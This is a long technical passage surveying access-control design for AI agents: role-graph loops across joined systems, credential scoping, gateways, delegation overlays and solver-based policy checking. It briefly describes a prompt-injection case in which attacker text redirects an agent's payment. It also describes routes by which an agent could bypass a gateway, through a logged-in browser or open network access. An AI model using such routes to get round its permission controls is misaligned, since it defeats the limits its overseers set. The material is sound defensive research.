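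The principle of autonomy requires that joining systems not remove any access within a system, and the principle of security requires that it not add any. The joined graph must therefore contain a path between two entities of the same system exactly when that system's own graph already had one.

The security principle is weaker than containment for an agent because it covers only pairs of entities within one system. New access between systems is allowed unless *R* forbids it, and *R* blocks only direct links, so an agent may still reach a forbidden entity by a longer route. A joined system can therefore satisfy both principles and still give an agent access that nobody approved.

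### A loop made of harmless links

The same model works for roles, with an arrow from one role to another if the first includes the second's permissions. Suppose a payroll system has two roles, payroll editor (*a1*) and payroll viewer (*a2*), and the editor role includes the viewer's permissions. A separate reporting service has the roles report designer (*b1*) and report runner (*b2*), and the designer role includes the runner's permissions.

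The company wants payroll viewers to build their own reports, so an administrator maps *a2* to *b1*. Some reports write corrections back to the payroll records, so another administrator maps *b2* to *a1*. Now follow the arrows from the viewer role:

```
a2 → b1    link between the systems
b1 → b2    inheritance in the reporting service
b2 → a1    link between the systems
```

An assistant with the payroll viewer role can now edit salaries. Testing each link separately wouldn't have revealed this:

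| Links in place | New access within payroll | New access within reporting |
|---|---|---|
| *a2* → *b1* only | None | None |
| *b2* → *a1* only | None | None |
| Both | *a2* gains *a1* | *b2* gains *b1* |

The last row shows a second violation. Payroll editors inherit the viewer's permissions, so a report runner can go from *b2* to *a1*, then to *a2* and *b1*. The four roles form a loop, so anyone who holds one of them has the permissions of all four.

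In an example from Shafiq and colleagues, a junior tax collection clerk in a county treasurer's office inherits the permissions of a property tax clerk in the county clerk's office. The property tax clerk inherits the permissions of a full tax collection clerk in the treasurer's office, so the junior clerk also gains the full clerk's permissions.

Two other links between the offices break a different rule, that nobody may hold the tax assessment and tax billing roles at the same time. The treasurer's tax collection manager may take on either role. One link gives this manager the permissions of the county clerk's property tax manager, and the other gives the property tax manager the permissions of the tax assessment role. The tax collection manager therefore has assessment permissions while working in the billing role. A check that looks only for roles the manager is never allowed to use would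 miss this violation, because only the combination is forbidden.

Managing each system separately doesn't avoid these problems. Niedermeier and Wittges (2024) say that an organisation that does this may lose track of what its users are authorised to do. Mapping roles between systems can help, but they warn that poorly chosen mappings may violate security guidelines.

### Finding a violation is easier than choosing the best repair

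To check a joined system, Gong and Qian compute every access reachable by following arrows, then compare the result with what each system allowed before. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of entities, so a company with a complete list of the systems' permissions can run the check whenever somebody proposes a new link.

Removing every link between the systems always fixes a violation, but it also ends all sharing between them. A simple procedure can preserve some sharing. It starts with no links, considers them one at a time, and keeps each one that doesn't cause a violation. The result is secure, and none of the rejected links can be added safely. But the order can affect how many links are kept, since keeping one early may rule out two others that could have been kept together.

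Even in Gong and Qian's model, which has very simple access lists, finding the largest secure set of links is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time. Maximising the total access, including indirect access, is also NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within a fixed number of links of the best one. Gong and Qian (1996), in *Computational issues in secure interoperation*, report that the problem is undecidable in a general setting, so no algorithm can solve every case.

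The hardness results are less of an obstacle for least privilege because an agent needs only enough access for its task, while Gong and Qian want to preserve as much sharing as possible. If a company can identify a few links that the task requires, it can check those in polynomial time without finding the largest secure set. The hard problem returns when many teams want different links and someone has to decide which to give up.

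The way systems are linked can also make it easier to check whether the combination is secure. Suppose one central system links to several others that have no direct links to each other. Gong and Qian prove that the whole arrangement is secure if and only if the central system forms a secure pair with each of the others. The result extends to any tree of systems, so a company can add a system by checking only its connection to its neighbour.

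Checking each pair of services is not enough when they are linked in a ring. If payroll links to reporting, reporting to a document service, and the document service back to payroll, each pair may pass the check even though the whole ring contains a loop. An agent gateway at the centre of a star avoids this only if the services have no other links. A reporting add-on that connects directly to payroll would create a ring that the gateway's administrators might not know about. Even a star with no other links protects only access within each system, so users of one outer system may still reach data in another.

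Choosing which link to remove raises a fairness question. *SERAT* (Shehab, Bertino and Ghafoor, 2005) uses a loop like the one in the payroll example. Removing the link from payroll to reporting would cut payroll users off from reports but let reporting users keep their access to payroll. Removing the other link would do the reverse. Either choice also blocks people who would have used the removed link harmlessly.

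One solution keeps both links and checks the path each user takes. A request carries a record of the roles the user has held in each system, and every system signs its part before passing the request on. If a payroll viewer reaches the editor role through the reporting system, the payroll system can detect from the record that the user started as a viewer and refuse the request. A user who started as a report runner can still use the link from reporting to the editor role.

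This preserves more legitimate access than removing links, and no central authority needs to know every system's permissions. But Shehab and colleagues assume that all administrators are trustworthy, and every system has to record and check the path. Many services that agents use don't record whether a request came from the agent or its user, so they would have no path to check.

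## Translating an approved policy into each service's terms

A company could write every rule for the staffing assistant in one central policy and check it for conflicts, gaps and dangerous links. The mail service would still decide whether to allow each request based on the token it receives, the request and its own rules. A restriction has no effect unless it reaches the service in a form the service can evaluate, or something else enforces it before the request arrives.

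### How a correct policy becomes a broad credential

Zhou and Zhang's mail example shows where a grant can lose its limits. The user lets the agent send a summary, *S*, to Alice:

| Stage | What it contains | Limit on content | Limit on recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's grant | Send *S* to Alice | *S* only | Alice only |
| Structured policy | Send *S* to Alice | *S* only | Alice only |
| Credential | Permission to send mail | None | None |
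| Mail service's check | Is the token valid, and does it allow sending? | None | None |

If the issuer leaves a restriction out of a token, every later check still passes correctly. Stricter verification wouldn't help, because a signature shows who issued the token but can't restore the missing restriction.

Zhou and Zhang separate the obligation to express the user's wishes from the obligation to enforce them. They recommend showing the user the limits at approval and recording the approved version, so that later checks enforce the same policy.

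### The containment condition

An implementation preserves a policy's restrictions if every effect it allows is one that the policy also allows. Zhou and Zhang write this as:

```
α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

- *P* is the approved policy.
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls allow, described as concrete operations, such as a call to the mail service with particular arguments.
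- α translates concrete operations into the policy's vocabulary, such as "send *S* to Alice".
- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy allows, in the same vocabulary.
- ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right.

In the mail example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains only "send *S* to Alice", while *E*(*M*(*P*)) contains every call the mail service would accept with the token. One of those calls delivers *S* to Bob. α translates it as "send *S* to Bob", which isn't in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, so watching an agent behave well can't establish containment.

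Now suppose the company moves the token to a gateway that forwards only *S*, and only to Alice. If the agent has no other way to send mail, sending *S* to Alice is the only effect allowed, so the condition holds. Blocking all mail would also satisfy the condition, but it would not be sufficient because the agent could not send *S*.

According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check the condition under three assumptions:

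- The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects use a language in which a program can always reach an answer, such as Datalog, a simple rule language, or conditions over a finite set of values.
- α never omits a resource or recipient that a call might reach. If a message goes to a mailing list, for example, α has to include every member, because one of them may be an outside contractor.
- The agent has no route to the outside world that avoids the controls.

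When a policy limits a series of actions, both sides of the condition have to describe whole histories. If the user approved sending the summary once, two identical messages would each look acceptable on its own, but together they would break the policy.

### Mapping calls to resources

Somebody has to build α for each service, and this is most of the practical difficulty. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework that intercepts an agent's calls and works out which permissions each one needs. Every application supplies a tree of its resources, a list of actions and two functions. A calendar's tree might divide years into months and months into days, so a permission could be `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action "read".

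The permission function takes the name and arguments of a call and returns the permissions that are sufficient for it. For a call that reads events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, it could return those 46 days or round up to two whole months. The difference function then subtracts what the user has granted. If the permission function rounds up and the user has granted only January, the check runs like this:

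```
Needed:                   read January, read February
Subtract "read January":  read February
No grants left:           February is still needed, so refuse
```

Rounding up can block permitted work, but it can't give the agent extra access. If the function instead rounded down and returned only January for this call, AC4A would allow the call, and the agent would also read the first half of February. AC4A can't check whether the function matches what the application really does.

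Such errors are easy to make. Sharma and Grossman's sample calendar function, for example, chooses the action by looking for words such as "create", "add", "update" and "edit" in the call's name, and treats anything else as a read. A call named `delete_event` would therefore need only read permission.

The difference function must return every part of the original need that the grants don't cover, and nothing outside that need. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the function meets the second condition. But a function that always returned nothing would meet it, and the check would then approve every call.

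Even a correct mapping can't make distinctions that the permissions lack. In Sharma and Grossman's calendar, "write" covers both changing and deleting events. A user who grants it so that the agent can move one meeting also lets the agent delete the others that day. The containment condition still holds, because the policy allows writing. AC4A also can't yet compare amounts, so limiting purchases to under $200 would require a separate resource type for "checkout under 200 USD".

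Zhou and Zhang suggest a fuller description, which they call an effect contract. It would list the resources that a tool operation may access, the data it may send, the recipients of that data and the changes it may make in other systems. A contract for an invented mail tool might look like this:

```
operation:   send_mail
accesses:    files named in "attachments"
sends:       subject, body and attachments
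recipients:  every address in "to", "cc" and "bcc"
changes:     adds a copy to the user's Sent folder
```

A gateway could compare this contract with the grant before allowing a call. The comparison would expose a rule that checks only the `to` field. The gateway may block permitted work if the contract lists effects the tool can't produce, and it may miss a violation if the contract omits real effects.

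Effect contracts are a research proposal, and accurate ones would be hard to write for services whose code outsiders can't inspect. Zhou and Zhang suggest combining developers' descriptions with program analysis, sandbox trial runs and records of outgoing data, and marking any effects that remain uncertain.

### Putting the restriction in the credential

If a service's scopes are too broad, a more detailed token may carry the missing restriction. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a standard way for an application to request permissions as structured data. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to one merchant. If a mail service defined a suitable type, the director's grant could look like this:

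```
{
  "type": "send_mail",
  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipients": ["lena.ortiz@company.example"]
}
```

The authorization server asks the user to approve these details, then must make them available to the service that will enforce them. It must also reject any type or field it doesn't recognise. An unsupported restriction therefore causes an error instead of silently disappearing, as the restriction on the recipient did in the mail example.

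A detailed request can still cover more access than an application needs, because the values within one entry combine in every possible way. An entry listing "read", "write", "contacts" and "photos" covers reading and writing both contacts and photos. An application that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

A token can also carry ordinary scopes alongside the details, and Lodderstedt and colleagues leave how the two combine up to each API. If a mail service treated them as separate permissions, a token with a general sending scope and a details entry for Lena Ortiz would allow mail to anyone. The standard recommends that each API use only one of the two forms.

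The OAuth 2.0 RAR standard doesn't give services a common vocabulary. "Write" may include "read" in one API but not in another, so there is no general way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Zehavi (2026) notes that the standard has no metadata describing authorization details types, so developers have to learn about them through separate agreements. Zehavi's draft extension, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let applications look up that metadata automatically.

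*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines a way for a program to trade one token for another, such as a narrower one for a particular service. A request covers every listed scope at every listed service. If a gateway lists the scopes "read" and "send" for the document and mail services in one request, it requests four permissions, although the staffing summary needs only two. The gateway can avoid requesting the extra permissions by making a separate exchange for each service.

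Exchanging a token for a narrower one doesn't normally cancel the original. An agent that holds both can still use the broader token, so a gateway should make the exchange and give the agent only the narrower one. The narrower token also can't express a limit that the service doesn't support.

In Google Cloud Storage, for example, a program can exchange a token for one limited to particular buckets (containers for files) or to particular files within them, according to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*. The boundary that sets these limits can have up to ten rules.

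Small details in these rules can grant too much or too little access. One of Google Cloud's examples allows access to files whose names start with `customer-a`, which would also match the files of a customer called `customer-ab`. Granting too little access is the safer error, and it happens when a condition checks only file names. A program can then read the permitted files but not list them, because listing is an operation on the bucket.

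This method works only with Cloud Storage, according to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*. The company could use it for the staffing plan if that were a file in a bucket, but not for the salary table in BigQuery. For other Google Cloud services, Google suggests creating several service accounts with different roles.

### Keeping the broad credential in a gateway

A gateway can enforce a limit on recipients even if the mail service has no such limit. The gateway keeps the `gmail.send` token, and the agent asks it to send each message. Surapani and colleagues favour this kind of check at the point of use over a broad credential issued at the start of a task.

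*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tests a controller that checks arguments before a tool runs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. An attacker's text then tells the agent to pay $100 to a different account. The tool and amount are the same, so a list of allowed tools wouldn't stop the payment. ToolFence blocks it because the account number doesn't come from the bill the user specified.

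When agents using the model Qwen3-max were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the material agents read, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. Task completion without attacks fell by 2.0 percentage points. On the tasks that Li and colleagues timed, agents took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without it, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, a defence that tracks data through a special interpreter.

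These results don't show that ToolFence contains an agent. A language model translates the user's request into ToolFence's rules, and another can approve a tool the rules omit. Either model could allow something the user didn't intend, and the controller would enforce the mistaken rule as written.

A gateway also concentrates risk because it holds the full `gmail.send` permission. An attacker who takes it over can email anyone, whereas the narrow token in the previous approach would limit the attacker to emailing Lena Ortiz.

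### Adding a layer over existing policies

A company that already stores its permissions as relationships can add agents to that model without rewriting its rules for people. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, define an operator that does this for systems such as OpenFGA. It adds new types for agents, sessions and scopes. A scope here is an area of work, such as a project or department, rather than an OAuth scope. The operator then changes each permission that the company selects. For viewing a document, the new rule is:

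```
can_view = original viewers
           or (agents in the document's scope
               and agents with a delegation from a viewer)
```

Suppose the director may view the staffing plan and delegates to the assistant for one hour. The assistant can open the plan if it also has an active session in the plan's scope or in a scope that contains it. An agent may delegate to another agent, so the system follows the chain of delegations back to a person.

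Ibrahim and Li prove three results:

- Existing users keep exactly the access they had.
- An agent gets access only if some person has the original permission, a valid chain of delegations connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in a suitable scope.
- If a change leaves no such combination of person, chain and session, the agent loses access.

The proofs require that new names don't clash with old ones, that agents are separate from existing users, and that only people who already have a permission can delegate it. Folder inheritance must also work the same way in the old and new rules, and the rules must not refer to each other in endless loops.

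The guarantee keeps an agent within some person's access, which is weaker than keeping it within a grant. In the published schema, one delegation covers every permission the company selects. If the company selects both viewing and editing, and the director can edit the plan, the assistant can edit it too unless a condition on the delegation prevents this.

The rule also checks the delegation and the session separately. Suppose the director and a facilities manager both delegate to the same assistant, but only the director may view the staffing plan. If the assistant opens a session in the plan's scope while working for the manager, it can read the plan because the director's delegation is still valid. The theorem still holds, even though the manager's task has used the director's access. Giving the assistant a separate identity for each user prevents this.

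Ibrahim and Li measured the cost on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The table shows the smallest and largest case for each, with times relative to the original model:

| Case | Relationships with the added layer | Median check time | Mean check time | Median time to add a delegation and session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, smallest | About 150 | 1.10× | 1.10× | 5.15 ms |
| Drive, largest | About 786,000 | 1.30× | 2.20× | 9.42 ms |
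| Slack, smallest | About 120 | 1.00× | 1.01× | 4.50 ms |
| Slack, largest | About 387,000 | 1.22× | 2.16× | 5.23 ms |

Across all 13 cases, the median check took at most 1.32 times as long as before and always less than 7 milliseconds. That would add little delay for an agent that already waits seconds for a model's answer. The means rose more because some checks in the large cases were much slower. The comparison may overstate how much the layer itself slows checks, since the tests with agents also wrote new relationships while checking permissions, and the tests of the original model only ran checks.

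The layer works best for limiting which resources an agent can reach, because limiting recipients still requires a check of each address before sending.

### When a tool changes but keeps its name

Suppose the assistant sends the staffing summary through a vendor's tool called `send_mail`. After an update, the tool has the same name and arguments but also uploads each message to an outside analytics firm, so the salary figures in the summary now leave the company.

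The restriction doesn't prevent this in any of the three places it could go. The gateway finds Lena Ortiz's address in the arguments and allows the call. A narrow mail token doesn't help, because the upload doesn't go through the mail service. The added layer checks only whether the assistant has permission to use a resource, and that permission hasn't changed.

If the updated tool instead sends the extra copy as a BCC through the mail service, a token that names Lena Ortiz as the only recipient would make the service refuse the message. The gateway would still miss the BCC, because the tool adds it after the gateway's check. This is a strong reason to put a restriction in the credential whenever the service can enforce it.

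AC4A would keep using its old permission function until somebody updated it. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these mappings their framework's most significant practical limitation. New features can also widen access. In their example, a calendar adds working hours as a new resource under each day. Agents with permission for a day automatically get its working hours, which keeps old permissions working but exposes information that no user approved.

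An effect contract would reveal the upload only if somebody updated the contract. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing a tool's code, its developer's specification and its network traffic between versions, then checking whether existing grants cover any new effect. They also describe ETDI, a system in which providers sign versioned definitions of their tools. A signature can reveal that a definition has changed, but a vendor can change the program behind a definition without changing the definition itself.

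If the company runs the tool on its own machines, it can block connections to every address except the mail service. This stops the upload even if no one predicted it. If the vendor hosts the tool, the company can't block these connections and has to rely on the vendor's description.

### A route around the gateway

Suppose the gateway allows mail only to Lena Ortiz, but the assistant can also use a browser in which the director is logged in to Gmail. The assistant can then write to anyone. The gateway's rule is correct, but it doesn't apply to mail sent through the browser. The containment condition fails because the allowed effects include everything the browser can do.

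A narrow token remains narrow wherever the assistant uses it, but it doesn't restrict other credentials, such as a browser session or an original token left over from an exchange. In Ibrahim and Li's layer, programs called controller clients intercept an agent's actions and ask for a decision, so an action that bypasses those clients also bypasses the policy. If a service ran the check itself, the check would cover every route to that service's data.

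AC4A can apply the same permissions to API calls and to a browser it controls. In the browser, it hides protected parts of a page before the agent can view or use them. A configuration file identifies those parts, and anything the file doesn't match stays visible. If a redesign changes the page's structure, the file may no longer match a protected calendar, and the agent could read the calendar without permission.

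Controls closer to the network depend less on page layout. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which links actions such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry them out and intercepts those requests in the browser. They also describe AgentBound, which confines MCP server processes.

For the staffing summary, the company can keep the `gmail.send` token in the gateway, run the assistant on a machine that can connect only to the gateway, and leave the director's browser session off that machine. If the machine allowed other connections, the assistant could upload the salary figures to a public website that doesn't require a login, even if it had no other credentials.

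## Checking a combined policy by machine

Once every request has to go through the gateway, the company depends on the gateway's policy being right. An administrator can test only the requests somebody thinks of. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, can cover every request the formula describes. Any values it finds describe a specific request. If it proves that there are none, the formula is unsatisfiable and no such request exists.

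### Four questions as formulas

For a request *r*, let permit_A(*r*) mean that policy *A* permits it, and define deny_A(*r*) and na_A(*r*) ("not applicable") in the same way.

| Question | Formula | What a satisfying request is |
|---|---|---|
| Does *A* allow anything *B* doesn't? | permit_A(*r*) ∧ ¬permit_B(*r*) | Access that *A* adds |
| Does any request lack an answer? | na_A(*r*) ∧ na_B(*r*) | A coverage gap |
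| Do *A* and *B* conflict? | (permit_A(*r*) ∧ deny_B(*r*)) ∨ (deny_A(*r*) ∧ permit_B(*r*)) | A conflict |
| What did an edit change? | The old and new decisions on *r* differ | A request the edit affects |

If the first formula is unsatisfiable, *B* subsumes *A*. When *A* is the combined policy and *B* is the grant, this is the containment condition applied to the gateway's rules.

The tool has to look for gaps and conflicts in the component policies, because the combined decision can hide both, as Cedar's DENY does. A conflict can be deliberate, since every ban that makes an exception to a permission creates one. Margheri and colleagues also define a stricter property, disjointness, which requires that no request get a permit or a denial from both policies, even if the two decisions agree. *Access-Control Policies via Belnap Logic* (2008) provides a query language for analysing policies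 in PBel.

### One check on the staffing summary

Suppose a request to the gateway has five fields: an action, a resource, a recipient (`to`), a copied recipient (`cc`) and the hour. The grant covers the director's three steps. The combined policy has a permission for each step and the IT department's evening ban, but whoever wrote the mail rule forgot about `cc`:

```
Grant:
     (action = read  and resource = staffing-plan)
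  or (action = query and resource = staff-table)
  or (action = send  and to = Lena and cc = "")

Combined:
  (   (action = read  and resource = staffing-plan)
   or (action = query and resource = staff-table)
   or (action = send  and to = Lena) )
  and not (action = send and hour >= 18)
```

To test containment, the administrator gives the solver the formula "Combined and not Grant". Solvers use faster methods, but the reasoning amounts to this:

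1. If the action is "read", the combined policy requires the resource to be the staffing plan. The grant allows that too, so "not Grant" is false.
2. The same happens with "query" and the staff table.
3. If the action is "send", the combined policy requires `to` to be Lena Ortiz and the hour to be below 18. The grant can then exclude the request only if `cc` isn't empty.
4. Nothing in the combined policy restricts `cc`, so any text will do.

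The solver might return this request:

```
action = send
to     = Lena
cc     = "x"
hour   = 0
```

The solver picks arbitrary values that satisfy the formula, so "x" isn't a real address, and any hour below 18 would have worked. The counterexample matters because `cc` can contain anything, including a competitor's address. Adding `cc = ""` to the mail rule makes the formula unsatisfiable.

Swapping the two policies gives "Grant and not Combined", which finds approved requests that the gateway refuses. One is a message to Lena Ortiz at 6 p.m. This refusal doesn't make the combined policy insufficient, because the assistant can send the summary earlier in the day.

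### Seeing what an edit changed

The containment check needs a written grant, but a company often has only the previous version of a policy and a general sense that it worked. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that can compare two versions of an XACML policy without a statement of what the policy should do.

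Margrave converts each version of the policy into a decision diagram, a graph that tests facts such as "the role is student" in a fixed order and ends in a decision. It then merges the two diagrams into one that ends in pairs of results, such as "not applicable before, permit now". Sixteen pairs are possible because each version can end in permit, deny, not applicable, or a marker for requests that the administrator has ruled out as impossible.

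In Fisler and colleagues' example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that only the new version permits. Four involve external grades, which only faculty should assign. An administrator could spot the mistake from that list without having written a rule about external grades.

Margrave can also check whether a policy satisfies stated properties, and it found that the first version of the policy let students assign grades. XACML lets one attribute hold several values, so a student could send a single request both to receive a grade and to assign one. The policy permitted students to receive grades and had no rule about students assigning them, so the whole request succeeded.

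Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on the policy of Continue, a program for managing academic conferences. The policy had 50 variables, one for each attribute and value it mentioned. Each of twelve property checks finished too quickly to time, and comparing two versions took 2 milliseconds. Some of the errors Margrave found came from the way they modelled the policy, while others looked like real bugs.

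### Why separate checks don't simply add up

Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, which performs the subsumption check on AWS IAM policies. It translates them for SMT solvers, which handle text and numbers as well as true-or-false statements. One of their examples compares these two policies:

- *X* lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers.
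- *Y* lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers.

Zelkova proves that *Y* allows everything *X* does. *Y* is more permissive, because it also lets any member of the public read the class roster. If *X* were the approved policy, *Y* would still pass every test that used only requests *X* allows.

Zelkova users write the limit they want to check as another IAM policy, so they don't have to learn a separate language. By 2018, AWS services were running Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It then reported only how two policies compared, and returning a concrete request was future work.

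Zelkova analyses individual policies, but an AWS decision can depend on several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why the separate results can't simply be combined. In its example, a role named Ace in account 111 tries to read a file in a storage bucket owned by account 222. Because the request crosses accounts, both accounts have to allow it. The bucket's policy can allow account 111 as a whole, and that account can pass the access on to Ace.

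| Case | Does Ace's policy allow the request? | Does the bucket's policy allow Ace by name? | Does the bucket's policy allow account 111? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| B | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |

Separate checks of Ace's request would produce only the second and third columns. Those columns are the same in cases B and C, but AWS refuses one request and allows the other, so no rule that combines only those two answers can be right in both cases. Barnett and colleagues' tool evaluates the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the requester and once with account 111. It then allows the request if no policy denies it, Ace's policy allows it, and the bucket's policy allows either Ace or the account.

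The same problem could affect an agent whenever one service passes on access that another service granted to a group or company. A tool that searches each service's policy only for the agent's name could miss access that the agent has.

### Requests with missing facts

A solver finds attacks that rely on leaving a fact out of the request only if its formulas allow for missing facts. For each fact, Zelkova has a separate variable for whether the request includes it. Backes and colleagues use Zelkova on a message queue that is supposed to accept messages from one source. The policy's condition, `ForAllValues:ArnEquals`, also holds if the request doesn't name a source, so anyone can send a message, as Zelkova correctly reports.

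Margheri and colleagues designed the policy language FACPL. Its translation into formulas gives each fact a value and two flags, one for "missing" and one for "wrong type". Each policy becomes four formulas, one each for permit, deny, not applicable and indeterminate. Margheri and colleagues prove that for any request, exactly one of the four is true, the one for the policy's actual decision. The proof excludes policies whose evaluation may stop early, because the stopping point can't be predicted during translation.

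With this translation, a solver can check whether adding facts to an incomplete request could change the decision. For example, the policy permits the request from the contractor in the operations group who leaves out their employment status. The solver can find that the policy denies the same request when the status "contractor" is added.

Cedar deals with part of the problem before any request arrives. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that checks policies against a schema, which lists the kinds of user, resource and fact that requests can contain. The validator rejects any policy that reads an optional fact without first testing that it is present. If the schema marked `lateApproval` as optional, the validator would reject a version of the IT department's evening ban that lacked the `has` test, which Cedar could otherwise silently skip at 8 p.m. Cutler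 and colleagues proved the validator sound in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. The guarantee holds only if requests and stored data match the schema, so the gateway has to enforce that too.

### Languages that keep the checks decidable

Cedar's designers left out general loops and allowed only simple text matching so that a solver can always settle questions such as whether two sets of policies are equivalent. According to Cutler and colleagues, the analysis is sound, meaning that if it finds no difference between two sets of policies, there is none, and complete, meaning that any difference it reports could really occur.

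Completeness required extra work because Cedar's groups can contain other groups. Without constraints on this nesting, a solver could place team A inside team B and team B inside team A, then report a violation that no real company could have. Ruling out such loops for every possible group would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues rule them out only for the finite set of users, groups and resources that a policy's expressions refer to.

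One demonstration of the analysis uses a to-do list application. A programmer tries to simplify the policies by moving a ban on interns creating lists into the rule that lets users create and view their lists. The analyser returns a counterexample in which an intern can no longer see which lists he owns. Checks like this on three example applications averaged 75.1 milliseconds.

Rego, a widely used policy language, lets policy writers define their own rules for searching data and combining decisions. It is based on Datalog, and whether two Datalog programs always give the same results is undecidable. This limits Zhou and Zhang's suggestion of using Datalog to check containment. A program can always evaluate a Datalog policy on given facts, but no program can always determine whether one policy contains another over all possible facts, because running that check in both directions would decide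 whether the two were equivalent. A company that uses Datalog to check containment therefore needs a restricted form of the language or a fixed, finite set of facts.

The four tools make different compromises:

| Tool | What it accepts | A measured result | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margrave | Part of XACML | 2 ms to compare two versions of the conference policy | It can't handle complex conditions |
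| Zelkova | AWS IAM policies | 99% of a million questions answered within 160 ms | It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time |
| Cedar's analyser | Cedar policies that pass validation | 75.1 ms on average | Authors can't write everything that Rego allows |
| FACPL's translation | FACPL policies without early stopping | About 120 ms to check the conference policy for gaps | Some checks take hours or never finish |

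The times come from different questions and machines, so they don't show which tool is fastest. Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete, but most real policies are easy to check. FACPL's slow cases involve attributes that hold sets of values. In a test with 3,905 policies, one check took two hours with 100 attributes, 20 of them sets. With 1,000 attributes, 200 of them sets, it didn't finish. A company should treat an unfinished check or an "unknown" result as a failure, because neither rules out a violation.

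### Checks on an agent platform

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, applies this kind of analysis to agent policies. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that teams could describe a rule in ordinary language and have the platform convert it to Cedar. According to AWS's documentation, the platform validates each candidate policy against the tools' schema, then uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions that can never be true.

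Some of these problems are visible in a single policy. A permission that no request can satisfy is almost certainly a mistake, and so is a rule for one task that permits every request. The faulty mail rule for the staffing summary permits some messages and refuses others, so only a comparison with the grant reveals the missing limit on `cc`. If a language model writes both the grant and the policy from the same sentence, it may leave the limit out of both, and the comparison will not reveal the omission.

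### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers the model of a service, which may differ from the service itself. Suppose the mail tool also accepts a `bcc` field that the schema omits. The solver will correctly report that the corrected policy stays within the grant, since no request in its model has a `bcc` field. If the real gateway passes on fields it doesn't recognise without checking them, the assistant can still copy in a competitor.

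AWS can test its models against the real systems. Barnett and colleagues compared their model with AWS's authorization engine and documentation, and the unusual cases they found led AWS to correct the documentation. Cutler and colleagues ran random inputs through both the Lean model of Cedar and the program that customers use. Their testing found nearly two dozen bugs. A company whose agent uses an outside mail service can't inspect that service's code, so it can only send test requests and compare the results with its own model.

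Assumptions about users can also make a check pass too easily. When Fisler and colleagues let relatives of faculty take classes, Margrave found that a professor married to another professor could both assign and receive external grades. They fixed this by adding a constraint that nobody is both a faculty member and a relative of one. The policy then passed, but some professors are married to each other, so something outside the policy has to enforce the constraint.

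Even an accurate model can't show that a rule differs from what its author intended. In the counterexample for the staffing summary, the hour was 0. The IT department wanted to stop automated mail overnight, but `hour >= 18` stops applying at midnight, when the hour returns to 0, so the assistant can send mail at two in the morning. The containment check doesn't report this, because the director's grant allows mail at any hour. To catch the error with a formula, someone would have to write down when the ban should end, and anyone who thought of that would probably have written the rule correctly.

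One way around this is to show people what a policy allows and let them object. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service that finds properties of a customer's policies and lists them so the customer can confirm which ones were intended. According to *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, its engine reduces a complex policy to a short set of statements about who has access. A similar summary for the gateway might include "the staffing assistant can send mail from midnight to 6 p.m.", which the IT department would recognise as wrong. This approach suits a standing policy that an administrator reviews occasionally. It is less reliable for grants that a user approves many times a day, because South expects users to approve requests by reflex, and those who do may not read the summaries either.

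## Finding the smallest set of permissions for a task

The director's grant may be broader than the task needs, even if the policy stays within it. To check, someone has to compare the sets of permissions that would let the assistant finish the task and pick the smallest, and "smallest" can be defined in several ways.

### What "smallest" means

Suppose the assistant could work out the actual staffing costs with any of these sets of permissions:

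| Permissions | Kinds of operation | Resources | Most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the finance reports | 1 | 200 reports | Individual salaries |
| Query and export the staff table | 2 | 1 table | Individual salaries |
| Read, refresh and edit the team dashboards | 3 | 12 dashboards | Team totals |

The finance reports require the fewest kinds of operation, the staff table is the narrowest resource, and the dashboards hold the least sensitive data. The company has to decide which of these criteria matters most before a program can select one of the three.

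Some comparisons don't depend on that decision. If one set of scopes allows every operation that another allows and more besides, it is larger. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, builds a definition on this. Let *M*(*s*) be the operations that scope *s* allows, and let *A*(*F*) be all the operations that a set of scopes *F* allows:

```
A(F) = the union of M(s) for every scope s in F
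F is sufficient for task T   if  T ⊆ A(F)
F is smaller than G          if  A(F) ⊊ A(G)
```

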